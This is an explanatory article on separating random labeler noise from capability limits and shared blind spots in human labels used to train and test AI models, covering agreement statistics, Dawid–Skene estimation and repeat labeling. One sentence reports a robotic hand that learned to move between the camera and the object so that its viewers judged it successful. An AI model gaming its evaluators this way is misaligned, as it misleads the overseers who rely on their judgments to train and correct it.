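# Telling random labeling errors from the limits of what labelers can judge on hard tasks

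## What are labeler noise and capability limits, and why does the difference matter?

Companies that build AI models use human judgments to train and test them. A person marks a model's answer right or wrong, or picks the better of two answers. Each judgment is a label, and the person who makes it, or an AI model used in their place, is a labeler.

Labelers make errors, and they make more of them on hard tasks. Some errors are noise, where the labeler was tired or skipped a line and would answer differently tomorrow. Others come from capability limits, and these recur because labelers lack the knowledge, skill or time to see what is wrong with an answer. Collecting more labels averages out the noise, but it doesn't help with a mistake in a proof that none of the labelers can follow.

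Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) distinguish labeler noise from capability limits in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey of what goes wrong when developers train models on human judgments. They class simple mistakes from limited time, attention or care as "tractable", meaning that better practice could address them. They class the inability to evaluate difficult tasks as "fundamental", because people can judge such tasks badly even with perfect information and plenty of time. They also acknowledge that the boundary isn't sharp. Nobody can eliminate simple mistakes entirely, and some are correlated across labelers, which makes them harder to average away.

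### How labels enter training

The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) breaks into three steps. First, developers train a language model to follow instructions. Second, they show labelers two answers to the same question and ask which is better, often on a scale from "A much better" through a tie to "B much better". They use these pairwise preferences to train a second model, called a reward model, which gives each answer a numerical score for quality. Third, the language model generates many answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely.

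A formula called the Bradley–Terry model connects the labelers' choices to the reward model's scores. If the reward model gives answer A the score *a* and answer B the score *b*, it predicts that a labeler will choose A with probability 1 / (1 + e^(*b* − *a*)). Equal scores predict an even split, and a lead of about 0.85 predicts that 70% of labelers will choose A. Training adjusts the scores until the predictions fit the labels. The formula doesn't include whether A is correct, so if most labelers pick the wrong answer to some kind of question, the reward model that fits them best gives the wrong answer the higher score. Even a careful preference is limited evidence that an answer is correct because, as Lambert notes, the chosen answer only has to be better than the alternative shown, and both may be wrong.

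Some training bypasses labelers. In mathematics and programming, developers can often check an answer automatically and reward the model for passing. Where no such check exists, they increasingly use rubrics, which are lists of criteria for one question, and an AI judge applies them to each answer. Rubrics narrow the judgment, but a person or a model still has to choose the criteria and decide whether an answer meets them.

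Testing a model also depends on labels. Ideally, evaluators would compare its answers with gold labels, which they know are correct from evidence independent of the labelers under test, such as running a program or checking a diagnosis against a later biopsy. On many hard tasks, they have no such evidence and must rely on more human opinion.

### The kinds of error, and one that is not an error

Labeler noise is error that varies between labelers or occasions and has no consistent direction, so averaging reduces it. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a labeler checking the claim that Venus is closer to the Sun than Earth is. The labeler marks it true on one occasion and false on another because of fatigue or distraction. A second opinion would probably correct the error.

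A capability limit is a lack of knowledge, skill or time that stops a labeler from judging an item correctly. In another example from Chew and colleagues, a labeler without medical expertise sees the true claim that vitamin D deficiency can increase the risk of bone fractures and marks it false twice. Asking that person a third time is pointless, but a nurse might know the answer. A capability limit can also produce inconsistent answers, because a labeler who cannot tell may guess differently each time.

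A systematic error recurs whenever an item has a certain property. For example, a teacher might give higher marks to neatly written essays regardless of their content. In preference data, the property is often length or formatting, both of which Lambert lists among the biases that labelers can pass on to a model. A systematic error does not prove a lack of ability, since the teacher may be able to judge the content well. Sometimes the error comes from what labelers are shown. Casper and colleagues recount an experiment in which people judged a robotic hand from flat images of a three-dimensional scene. The hand learned to move between the viewers and the object instead of toward the object, and the viewers could not tell the difference.

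A blind spot is a systematic error that most of the available labelers share, so their majority answer is wrong. For example, Reno, Nevada, is farther west than Los Angeles because the California coast slants to the southeast, but most people believe the opposite. This example comes from *Does the "surprisingly popular" method yield accurate crowdsourced predictions?*, a study of crowd judgments. Polling a thousand people instead of ten would only make the wrong answer look more certain.

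Legitimate disagreement differs from all of these because each of the conflicting labels is defensible. Chew and colleagues imagine two people deciding whether "You're being ridiculous" is offensive. One says yes both times, the other says no both times, and neither has made a mistake by their own standard. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health* (2026) warns that when experts rate answers using different frameworks, averaging their ratings produces a label that reflects no expert's judgment.

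The terms overlap because noise and systematic error are patterns in the labels, whereas a capability limit is a cause that can produce either pattern. Labelers who can't judge an item may make consistent errors, or they may guess in ways that look just like noise. Much of the older vocabulary describes only the pattern. Machine-learning researchers call label errors "completely at random" when their probability depends on nothing about the item, and "not at random" when it depends on the item's features. *Calibration improves detection of mislabeled examples* (2025) puts random human slips in the first category, as probably easy to fix, and errors on items that people find hard to classify in the second, as harder to fix. Social scientists say that random error lowers reliability, while systematic error threatens validity, which is whether the labels measure what they are meant to measure.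 Fang, Garcia Bernardo and van Kesteren (2026), in *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation*, point out that conclusions drawn from systematically wrong labels can mislead even in large samples.

### Per-item accuracy

Per-item accuracy, written *p*, puts errors on a common scale for items that have a correct answer. It is the probability that a labeler drawn at random from the pool judges a given item correctly. It depends on both the item and the pool, so the vitamin D claim might have a *p* of 0.6 among passers-by and 0.98 among nurses.

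The mathematics goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet, who studied majority decisions in 1785. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) gives the modern version, in which voters choose independently between two answers and each has the same chance of being right. If that chance is above one half, the probability that the majority is right rises toward 1 as the group grows, and if it is below one half, the probability falls toward 0. The table shows how often a majority of independent labelers picks the right one of two answers.

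| Per-item accuracy *p* | 1 labeler | 5 labelers | 25 labelers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 70% | 84% | 98% |
| 0.6 | 60% | 68% | 85% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 0.4 | 40% | 32% | 15% |
| 0.3 | 30% | 16% | 2% |

Above one half, then, voting finds the right answer, slowly if *p* is only a little above. At one half the labelers are guessing, and a vote among guessers is another guess. Below one half the item sits in a blind spot, and each added labeler makes the wrong answer more certain. (One half is the dividing line only when there are two possible labels. With more, the right answer merely has to be the most common one.)

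A labeler's average accuracy over a whole test is the wrong number to use in Condorcet's theorem, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains. Voters share evidence, concepts and training, so their mistakes tend to coincide even if they never speak to each other. Fixing the particular case, with its evidence and circumstances, goes a long way toward restoring independence, because the shared influences no longer vary. But then the voters must be right more often than wrong on that particular case, and on some cases they will not be. The encyclopedia's example is a trial in which the witnesses seem honest but are lying. Labelers can average well above one half and still be usually wrong on items like this, which is the reason to measure accuracy item by item.

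### Two pools that are both right 70% of the time

Suppose five labelers must each decide whether an answer is right or wrong, and each has a 70% chance of being correct on every item, independently of the others. The majority is correct when three, four or five of them are, which has probability 10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 0.7⁵, or about 84%. Inter-annotator agreement is poor, though, because any two labelers agree only when both are right or both are wrong, which happens 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of the time.

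Suppose five other labelers all know the same 70% of the items and all miss the same 30%. Each scores 70%, like the labelers in the original group, but their majority vote also scores 70%, and so would the majority vote of five hundred people like them. Because they always agree with each other, a manager who judged the two groups by agreement would keep this one, even though voting cannot improve it. Shirasuna and Honda (2023), in *Can individual subjective confidence in training questions predict group performance*, make the same point with a hypothetical group of five people answering three questions, where the majority vote helps if the members make different mistakes and does nothing if they make the same ones.

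Real pools presumably fall somewhere in between, where voting can even reduce accuracy. Suppose *p* is 0.95 on two thirds of the items and 0.2 on the remaining third, so the average is again 70%. A majority of five gets nearly all of the easy items right but only about 6% of the hard ones. Overall accuracy drops slightly, to about 69%, despite five times the labeling budget.

### Inconsistency is not proof of carelessness

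A labeler who answers the same question differently on Monday and Thursday may not have been paying attention, or may be unable to judge the question. A labeler who compares two proofs and can follow neither will change their answer about half the time, however hard they try. These changes look like noise in the record, but they come from a capability limit. Averaging the answers does not help, because the probability *p* that each one is correct is one half.

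Carragher and Hancock (2026), in *Two Out of Three Ain't Bad*, give some evidence of how much conscientious people's answers vary when they repeat a task. They had 113 people judge whether each of 80 pairs of photographs showed the same person, then do the whole task twice more in the same session. Average accuracy was 81.8% in the first round, 81.0% in the second and 80.8% in the third. But participants judged only 65.5% of the pairs correctly all three times, so some of the pairs they got right changed from round to round. Carragher and Hancock take the steady accuracy as a sign that people were not responding carelessly. They suggest that each response is drawn from an internal range of possible responses, and that random influences can tip it either way. Participants may still have had occasional lapses of attention, but the pattern can be explained without them.

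Averaging one person's three responses raised accuracy to 84.0%, and averaging responses from three different people raised it to 88.5%. The largest gains came on pairs that individuals judged correctly about 70% of the time. The researchers expected little benefit on pairs near chance, where a crowd's decision stays close to the threshold, as an individual's does. Matching faces is very different from checking a proof, and the participants were online volunteers working for a small payment, but the gains roughly fit the table above.

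### What the diagnosis decides

Labels are expensive: Lambert describes a contract of about $500,000 for preference data as a smaller one. Collecting five labels per item instead of one means either paying several times as much or covering a fifth of the items. The extra labels are worth paying for if most errors are noise, but they don't help if labelers are guessing. If labelers share a blind spot, the extra labels create false confidence, because a lopsided vote makes an item look settled and nobody checks it again.

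When the labelers lack knowledge that someone else has, it makes sense to hire a better judge, such as one nurse instead of five passers-by. When nobody available can judge the item unaided, the method itself has to change. Methods that let people supervise AI on tasks they could not judge alone are called scalable oversight. *Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback*, a workshop paper, lists some of the proposals, including asking labelers only questions they can easily answer and giving them an AI assistant. It also proposes building an estimate of what each labeler knows into the Bradley–Terry formula, so that a choice counts for less when the labeler seems to know too little to make it well.

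Practitioners have a rule of thumb, which in Lambert's version is that human preference data is "high-noise and low-bias" and preference data from AI models is low-noise and high-bias. If that were true for every task, collecting more human labels and filtering them better would usually be the right response to labeling errors. The rule is most plausible for tone and style, which Lambert considers the main focus of preference training. On hard technical questions, it is unclear whether human labelers have low bias.

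The labels alone do not resolve that doubt. If 70 out of 100 labelers choose one answer and 30 choose the other, the split fits a *p* of 0.7 and a *p* of 0.3 equally well. Only a gold label or other evidence from outside the vote can show which group was right.

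## What can agreement between labelers reveal, and what can it not?

Gold labels are scarce on hard tasks, so people who build datasets usually report how well their labelers agree instead. Passonneau and Carpenter (2014), in *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation*, describe the usual routine in language research. Two or more people independently label the same sample, and the researchers revise the instructions until agreement is high enough. Then one person labels each remaining item. The reasoning is that each item has many possible wrong labels but only one right one, so people who agree are probably right. This is least convincing when a task has only two labels, because then there is only one wrong label to choose.

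### Three measures of agreement

Percent agreement is the share of items on which two labelers give the same label. *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics* (Artstein and Poesio, 2008) gives an example in which two people sort 100 utterances into statements and requests for information.

| | A: statement | A: request | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| B: statement | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| B: request | 10 | 50 | 60 |
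| Total | 30 | 70 | 100 |

The two agree on 20 + 50 = 70 utterances, but some of that is luck. If each had handed out labels at random, in the proportions they actually used, both would have said "statement" on 0.3 × 0.4 = 12% of utterances and "request" on 0.7 × 0.6 = 42%. Chance alone would therefore produce 54% agreement. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining 46% the labelers achieved:

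κ = (0.70 − 0.54) / (1 − 0.54) ≈ 0.35

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance would produce.

Krippendorff's alpha equals 1 − *D*ₒ/*D*ₑ, where *D*ₒ is the observed disagreement and *D*ₑ is the disagreement expected if labels came at random from the pool of everyone's labels. The table above gives an alpha of about 0.34. Alpha works with any number of labelers and with missing labels. It can also weight disagreements by size, so that "A slightly better" against "A much better" counts less than "A much better" against "B much better".

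Correcting for chance makes studies with different sets of labels easier to compare, but the corrected agreement still doesn't measure quality. Suppose two labelers each judge 90% of items correctly and make their errors independently, so they agree on 82% of items. If half of the answers they review are correct, chance agreement is 50% and kappa is 0.64. If 95% of the answers are correct, chance agreement rises to 76% and kappa falls to 0.25, although the labelers are as accurate as before.

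Passonneau and Carpenter argue that a high kappa isn't necessary for good labels. It isn't sufficient either. Two labelers who both get every item wrong in a two-choice task have a kappa of 1. A milder version of this happened when annotators marked names in a collection of texts that one of the two researchers helped build. The annotators tended to miss the same hard-to-spot names, which raised their agreement.

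### From agreement to accuracy

Under strong assumptions, percent agreement does give an estimate of accuracy. Suppose there are two labels, every labeler has the same accuracy *a* on every item, and errors are independent. Two labelers agree when both are right, which has probability *a*², or when both are wrong, which has probability (1 − *a*)². Their agreement *A* is therefore

*A* = *a*² + (1 − *a*)²

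Rearranging gives 2*A* − 1 = (2*a* − 1)², and so

*a* = (1 ± √(2*A* − 1)) / 2

With 82% agreement, the square root is 0.8, so *a* is either 0.9 or 0.1. As with a vote that splits 70 to 30, the labels fit both values equally well, so choosing 0.9 means assuming that the labelers are right more often than not.

The estimate is also less precise than it looks. If two labelers agree on 82 items out of 100, the 95% confidence interval for their agreement runs from about 74% to 90%, which implies an accuracy of roughly 85% to 94%. Passonneau and Carpenter say that researchers rarely report such intervals for agreement.

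Labelers usually differ in skill, and then the agreement rate between two of them is not enough to work out how accurate each one is. *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data* (Platanios, Blum and Mitchell, 2014) shows that three labelers are enough, even without any known correct answers, as long as their errors are independent and each does better than chance. The labelers in the paper were classifiers, which are programs that sort items into categories. If two labelers have accuracies *a*₁ and *a*₂ and agree on a fraction *A*₁₂ of items, then 2*A*₁₂ − 1 = (2*a*₁ − 1)(2*a*₂ − 1). Three labelers form three pairs, which gives three equations for the three unknown accuracies. For example, if labelers 1 and 2 agree on 74% of items, 1 and 3 on 66%, and 2 and 3 on 62%, their accuracies must be 90%, 80% and 70%.

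Without independence the calculation breaks down. The general formula for two labelers is *A* = 1 − *e*₁ − *e*₂ + 2*e*₁₂, where *e*₁ and *e*₂ are their error rates and *e*₁₂ is the share of items that both get wrong. If both have the same error rate *e*, it becomes

*A* = 1 − 2(*e* − *e*₁₂)

Agreement therefore depends only on *e* − *e*₁₂, the share of items that a given labeler gets wrong and the other gets right. With 82% agreement, this share is 9%. The labelers might each be wrong on 10% of items, with both wrong on 1%, or each be wrong on 26%, with both wrong on 17%.

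Extra labelers add equations, but they also add unknowns, because every group of labelers has its own rate of shared error. Platanios and colleagues count *N* more unknowns than equations for any number of labelers *N*, so they choose the solution in which errors are as close to independent as the data allow. On two real datasets, their estimates came within a few percentage points of the true accuracy. But some of their classifiers relied on different evidence, such as a phrase's spelling or the words around it, which probably limited the errors they shared. We have less reason to expect that from people with the same training and guidelines.

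### Two worlds with the same labels

Agreement rates can hide a large amount of shared error. Suppose that in World 1, per-item accuracy *p* is 0.9 on every item. In World 2, *p* is 0.9 on 80% of the items and 0.1 on the other 20%, which form a blind spot. Labelers judge each item independently in both worlds. Two labelers then agree on 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of the items in World 1. They also agree on 82% in World 2, because the rate is the same for ordinary and blind-spot items.

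| | World 1 | World 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement between two labelers | 82% | 82% |
| Accuracy according to the formula | 90% | 90% |
| True accuracy of one labeler | 90% | 74% |
| True accuracy of a majority of five | 99% | 79% |

World 2 is the case from above in which labelers are wrong on 26% of items and share 17%.

No better statistic of agreement would separate the two worlds. World 1 becomes World 2 if we change the correct answer to a fifth of the items and leave every label as it is. Kappa and alpha stay the same because they are calculated from the labels alone. The pattern of votes is also the same in both worlds, with five labelers unanimous on 59% of items, split four to one on 33%, and split three to two on 8%.

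Agreement sets an upper limit on average accuracy. If *A* is the agreement rate and *p* is the chance that a label is correct, which can vary between items, then 2*A* − 1 equals the average of (2*p* − 1)². An average of squares is never smaller than the square of the average, so average accuracy can be at most (1 + √(2*A* − 1))/2. That is 90% when agreement is 82%, and 70% when agreement is 58%. Low agreement is therefore good evidence of a problem with the labels or the question. The cause might be carelessness, guessing or legitimate disagreement, and asking the same people again can help to separate these. High agreement is much weaker evidence that the labels are correct, because 82% agreement is also consistent with an average accuracy as low as 10%.

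### Estimating each labeler's errors without the answers

The best-known method for judging labelers without gold labels comes from *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979). The paper considers several doctors who had taken the same patients' histories and recorded different answers, when nobody knew the true ones.

The Dawid–Skene model estimates how common each true answer is, how likely each answer is for each item, and how often each labeler makes each kind of mistake. Each labeler's error rates are held in a table called a confusion matrix. For labelers who mark answers right or wrong, the matrix shows how often they accept right answers and how often they accept wrong ones. This is more useful than a single accuracy figure because it can identify a labeler who approves almost everything. But estimating the matrix takes more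 data. With five possible labels, each labeler's matrix has 20 numbers to estimate, and *Error Rate Bounds and Iterative Weighted Majority Voting for Crowdsourcing* (2014) warns that the full model often overfits small datasets.

The algorithm alternates between estimating the answers and estimating the labelers:

1. Give each item a provisional answer, usually the majority vote.
2. Treat these answers as correct, and count how often each labeler gave each label to items with each answer. Count how common each answer is as well.
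3. Use these rates to calculate the probability of every possible answer for each item. Reliable labelers now have more influence than unreliable ones.
4. Return to step 2 with the new probabilities, and stop when the estimates settle.

Passonneau and Carpenter give an example of step 3 in which the model overrules the majority. An item belongs to category 1 or category 2, and only 20% of all items belong to category 1. Ann and Ben (the names are added here) choose category 1, and Cal chooses category 2. Ann uses the label "1" on 75% of category 1 items but also, wrongly, on 40% of category 2 items. Ben's figures are 65% and 30%. Cal uses the label "2" on 80% of category 2 items and, wrongly, on only 10% of category 1 items. The model multiplies the frequency of each category by the chance that each labeler would respond as they did:

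- Category 1: 0.2 × 0.75 × 0.65 × 0.1 = 0.00975
- Category 2: 0.8 × 0.40 × 0.30 × 0.8 = 0.0768

Category 2 therefore has a probability of 0.0768 / (0.00975 + 0.0768), or 89%, despite losing the vote two to one.

The same arithmetic cancels out the labels of someone who answers without looking at the item. It can even extract information from a labeler who is consistently wrong, although if too many labelers are like that, the model can't be used to determine which group is right. Passonneau and Carpenter used the method to label the meanings of 45 words in context, with up to 25 crowd workers per sentence. Most of the labels had high estimated certainty, even for words on which trained annotators had agreed poorly, and collecting them cost less than half as much. But the model produced those certainty estimates, so they were only as reliable as its assumptions.

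### When labelers miss the same items

The main assumption is that labelers err independently once the true answer is fixed. *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (2021) states it together with a second assumption, that each labeler's behavior stays constant. Step 3 relies on independence when it multiplies the labelers' probabilities together. Under the model, if a proof contains an error and one labeler misses it, the next labeler is no more likely to miss it. This is false if some errors are glaring and others are subtle. In World 2, a labeler is wrong on 26% of all items, but on 65% of the items that another labeler got wrong.

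The Dawid–Skene model cannot detect this in World 2. The labels are the same as in World 1, so it produces the same estimates, including 90% accuracy for every labeler. If the two labels are equally common, each of five agreeing labelers multiplies the odds by 9, so the model puts the odds that a unanimous vote is correct at 59,049 to 1, even though about one in five unanimous votes in World 2 is wrong.

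Medical researchers use the same kind of model to estimate the accuracy of diagnostic tests when no perfect test exists. Their tests can also err on the same patients, because a severe infection is easier for every test to detect. In *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models*, Keddie, Baerenbold and colleagues (2023) simulated 500 patients who each took five tests, 1,000 times for each pattern of errors. When four of the tests tended to err on the same patients, a model that assumed independent errors gave biased estimates of accuracy, and its 95% intervals missed the true values too often. Shared errors generally make tests look more accurate than they are, according to *Accuracy of p53 Codon 72 Polymorphism Status Determined by Multiple Laboratory Methods*. But that study found no convincing sign of shared errors among its own genetic tests, so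 assuming independence is sometimes reasonable.

One response is to model the dependence. Keddie and colleagues recommend doing so even when researchers are unsure that it exists, since the more general model loses little precision. Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, tried it on six AI models used as judges. A weighted vote that assumed independence was right on 82% of items when the task was to judge whether a passage answered a question, 72% when it was to spot toxic comments, and 61% when it was to spot inaccurate summaries. A model that estimated the links between judges, still without gold labels, raised these figures to 90%, 79% and 68%. (For the toxic comments, "right" meant matching at least half of a group of human annotators, so that figure measures agreement with other labelers.)

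These gains are possible when the pattern of votes carries information about the truth. Balasubramanian and colleagues construct a case in which each judge is better than chance but the judges sometimes err together. They prove that a method assuming independence errs at a constant rate however many judges vote, while the best possible method makes almost no errors. The best method succeeds because the judges agree strongly only when the true answer is "yes", so a lopsided vote means "yes" even if most of the judges said "no". World 2 has no such pattern, since votes on blind-spot items look like votes on all the others.

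Researchers also have to know which form of dependence to model. *Latent Class Analysis*, an article on tests for the parasitic disease schistosomiasis, reports that with ten or fewer tests, it is usually very hard to distinguish two common forms using the data. Yet the choice of model substantially changes the estimated accuracy. As an alternative, the article discusses obtaining a gold standard for some patients.

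### The error that supervisors share

Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, work out what this problem means for training. They consider several weak supervisors, which are people or models whose imperfect labels train another model, called the student. Each supervisor's label for an item is a number equal to the true value *f* plus that supervisor's error *e*. Subtracting one supervisor's label from another's cancels *f* and leaves *e*₁ − *e*₂. Disagreement therefore shows how the supervisors' errors differ, but not any error they share, because that cancels too.

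The shared error affects which supervisor is more accurate, as well as the accuracy of their average. Suppose two supervisors give an essay scores of 6 and 4. The one who said 6 is closer if the true score is 7, and the one who said 4 is closer if it is 3. They differ by 2 points in both cases, so their disagreement doesn't indicate which one to trust.

Li and Cai build an example in which this changes what a developer should do. Each item has three independent features, *u*, *z* and *v*, each equally likely to be +1 or −1. Supervisor 1 predicts 2*u* + *z* + *v*, and supervisor 2 predicts −2*u* + *z* − *v*. The student can use *u* and *z* but not *v*. The true value is either ½*u* + *v* or its negative. The items, the predictions and every student that could be trained on them are identical in the two cases, but the results differ. The table gives errors as the average squared distance from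 the truth.

| | Truth is ½*u* + *v* | Truth is −½*u* − *v* |
|---|---|---|
| Error of supervisor 1 | 3.25 | 11.25 |
| Error of a student trained on supervisor 1 | 4.25 | 8.25 |
| Best weights for supervisors 1 and 2 | 5/8 and 3/8 | 3/8 and 5/8 |

Training a student on supervisor 1 makes the predictions worse in one case and better in the other. Unlabeled data can't help a developer decide whether to do it, and no method can guarantee more than a 50% chance of deciding correctly. The developer also has to choose how much weight to give each supervisor. The student's error is 2 with the best weights for the actual case and 3 with the best weights for the other case. Weighting the supervisors equally is safest, and gives an error of 2.25 in both cases.

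### How many gold labels it takes

In that example, one exact gold label would be enough to tell the two possible truths apart, because they have opposite signs on every item. Real problems have many possible truths, and gold labels contain some noise, so developers need more than one. Li and Cai show that how many they need depends on the decision.

A developer has to estimate the difference between two errors to decide whether a student will do better than the labels it learns from. This takes more gold labels when those labels are noisier, and four times as many when the difference is half as large. Checking many mixtures of supervisors at once also takes more gold labels, but the number grows slowly. In simulations, it rose from 175 to 749 as the number of unrelated comparisons grew from 2 to 256. When the comparisons were copies of one another, it stayed between 100 and 110.

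To choose the weights, the developer needs gold labels in proportion to the number of independent ways the candidate students differ. With five supervisors, that number is at most four, however large the student is. The expected loss from imperfect weights is roughly the noise variance times that number, divided by the number of gold labels, so doubling the gold labels halves the loss. Knowing exactly how the supervisors were trained can reduce the number of gold labels needed, but Li and Cai treat this knowledge as unavailable for language-model supervisors.

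They prove these results only for squared loss, which penalizes the square of each error, and for students that learn linearly from the labels, such as a linear model fitted on top of a fixed network. The results apply only approximately to ordinary fine-tuning, which changes the whole network. All their experiments use synthetic data, and they leave open how often a supervisor's accuracy is a poor guide to its value to a student in practice. The formulas for counting gold labels may therefore not apply to large language models, but the basic obstacle does, because the truth cancels out of any comparison between supervisors regardless of how the student learns.

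Gold labels also have to include the items that matter, and a random sample can miss a rare type entirely. In World 2, the majority vote of five labelers is wrong on about a fifth of items, so 20 random gold labels would miss all of those errors only 1% of the time. But if a blind spot covered 1% of items, 100 random gold labels would miss it 37% of the time.

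## How can repeated labeling split errors by source?

Two labelers may disagree because one slipped or because they differ in what they know or believe, and having each person label the same items twice helps separate these causes. Someone who gives two different answers to one item has probably not gained or lost much knowledge in between, so the change mostly comes from something temporary. If two people disagree with each other more often than they disagree with their own earlier answers, the excess comes from lasting differences between them. Errors that everyone makes every time don't show up in either comparison, so finding them still requires gold labels.

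In the full design, every labeler judges every item on two occasions, far enough apart that they have forgotten their first answers. At least a sample of the items also has gold labels.

### A label as a sum of effects

Chew and colleagues describe this design with a formula adapted from survey research and psychological testing. The label that labeler *i* gives to item *j* on occasion *t* is

*Y*ᵢⱼₜ = μⱼ + βⱼ + ρᵢ + σᵢⱼₜ

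Here μⱼ is the true label. The item effect βⱼ is the error that comes from the item being hard or unclear for everyone. The labeler effect ρᵢ is the error from a person's stable traits, such as a lack of training or a habit of approving too much. The occasion effect σᵢⱼₜ is the error from things that change between sittings, such as fatigue or a noisy room.

Because labels like "true" and "false" can't be added up, Chew and colleagues treat the sum as a tendency to give the right label, and convert it into a probability with an S-shaped curve. On the logistic curve, a tendency of 4 means a 98% chance of being right, 2 means 88%, and 0 means 50%. A labeler effect of −2 therefore lowers the chance of being right by 10 percentage points on an item with a tendency of 4, but by 38 points on a harder item with a tendency of 2.

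The formula has no term for a labeler who is good at medical questions and bad at legal ones. Statisticians call this an interaction between labeler and item, and it can be large. In *Two Emojis of Difference* (2026), people rated emojis that AI models had produced for various sentences. Stable differences between raters made up 29.1% of the variance from raters, items and noise. The interaction made up 22.9%, item difficulty 7.3% and residual noise 32.6%. The choice of AI model, which the test was supposed to measure, explained only 0.7% of the total variation. Making the results reliable by the usual standard would have taken 27 raters with the existing 290 sentences, and no number of extra sentences would have been enough with three raters.

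### A worked example

Suppose labelers choose between two labels. They agree with their own earlier labels 90% of the time, with each other 75% of the time, and with gold labels 70% of the time. Assume each labeler has a usual answer to every item, and each label has the same chance *s* of being a slip, or departure from that answer. Slips are independent of each other and of everything else.

1. **Slips.** One person's two labels match if neither is a slip or both are, so (1 − *s*)² + *s*² = 0.90. This rearranges to (1 − 2*s*)² = 0.80, which gives *s* ≈ 0.053. About 5% of labels are slips.
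2. **Differences between people.** Let *B* be the share of items on which two people have the same usual answer. On those items their labels match 90% of the time. On the others, their labels match only if exactly one of them slips, which happens 10% of the time. So 0.75 = 0.90*B* + 0.10(1 − *B*), and *B* = 0.8125. Their usual answers differ on 18.75% of items.
3. **Stable errors.** Let *q* be the share of items on which a labeler's usual answer is right. A label is right if the usual answer is right and there is no slip, or if the usual answer is wrong and a slip corrects it. So 0.70 = *q*(1 − *s*) + (1 − *q*)*s*, and *q* ≈ 0.724. Stable errors cover about 28% of items.
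4. **Personal and shared errors.** Where two usual answers differ, exactly one of them is wrong. Each labeler is therefore wrong alone on half of the 18.75%, or about 9% of items. The remaining 18% or so are errors that a second labeler shares.

Eliminating every slip would raise accuracy only from 70% to about 72%. Most of the errors are stable, and about two thirds of the stable errors are shared.

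Steps 1 and 2 need no gold labels, but the size of the shared error can't be estimated without them. If accuracy had been 85%, the same two agreement rates would have implied stable errors on about 11% of items, with only about 1.5% shared.

The 18% also doesn't measure the size of the blind spot, because it counts errors shared by two people rather than by a majority. The three figures fit a pool in which everyone is wrong on 17% of the items and most people are right on the rest. They fit equally well with a pool in which two thirds of labelers are wrong on 42% of the items and nobody is wrong elsewhere. To tell these pools apart, a researcher has to compare the votes of more than two people with the gold labels.

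### When slips cluster on hard items

The least realistic assumption is that slips are equally likely on every item. Suppose labelers never slip on 80% of the items and guess on the other 20%. Repeat agreement is 0.8 × 100% + 0.2 × 50% = 90%, as before. Agreement between people and accuracy also stay the same if, on the 80% without slips, two people agree 81.25% of the time and each is right 75% of the time.

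| | Slips spread evenly | Guessing on 20% of items |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat agreement | 90% | 90% |
| Agreement between people | 75% | 75% |
| Accuracy | 70% | 70% |
| Items with no usual answer | 0% | 20% |
| Items with a personal stable error | 9% | 7.5% |
| Items with a shared stable error | 18% | 12.5% |

The labelers are perfectly consistent on most items and guess on the rest. The formula would still give a slip rate of 5%, and a manager might conclude that they are slightly careless. Averaging would correct the slips in the first column but not the guesses in the second.

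Researchers can check whether slips cluster on certain items by having several people label each item twice and calculating repeat agreement for each item. If slips are spread evenly, agreement should be near 90% on every item. If they cluster, it will be near 100% on most items and near 50% on some.

When fingerprint examiners judged the same prints twice, their inconsistent decisions clustered on certain pairs. Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues (2012), in *Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners*, retested 72 examiners about seven months after an initial test. Each examiner compared 25 pairs of prints from the earlier test without being told that they had seen them before. The researchers had chosen pairs that were hard to judge, and knew which ones came from the same finger. Examiners repeated 90.0% of their decisions on matching pairs and 85.9% on nonmatching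 pairs. But consistency was very high on some pairs and very low on others, and it was lower on pairs that examiners themselves called difficult. Most changes were to "inconclusive", and Ulery and colleagues attribute much of the variation to borderline cases that examiners had to put into one category or another.

Because the true answers were known, the study also shows how often errors recurred. When an examiner had wrongly ruled out a true match, they did so again 30% of the time. These examiners had made that error on 8.8% of matching pairs in the initial test, so purely random errors should have recurred at about that rate. The higher figure means that some of the errors were stable, although most did not recur. The opposite error, declaring a match between different fingers, was very rare. None of the four such errors that were retested recurred, and no two examiners had made that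 error on the same pair.

### What repeat agreement looks like in practice

Researchers who build language datasets seldom measure repeat agreement. In *Consistency is Key*, Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2023) searched an archive of more than 80,000 papers on language processing and found 56 that reported it. Most of the 56 either had people relabel items in the same session or gave too little information to tell. Two compared different intervals, and both found that people were less consistent after longer ones. When repeats come quickly, people may be remembering their earlier labels as much as judging the items again, which would make the slip rate look too low.

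Abercrombie and colleagues also ran their own experiment, in which sixteen crowd workers labeled 50 items in each of four tasks, then labeled the same items again two weeks later. The tasks were spotting offensive language, classifying sentiment, deciding whether one sentence follows from another (entailment), and deciding whether an expression refers to something (anaphora).

| Task | Agreement between people | Repeat agreement |
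|---|---|---|
| Offensive language | 68.3% | 74.4% |
| Sentiment | 63.6% | 69.2% |
| Entailment | 58.6% | 72.6% |
| Anaphora | 76.2% | 80.5% |
| Overall | 66.7% | 74.2% |

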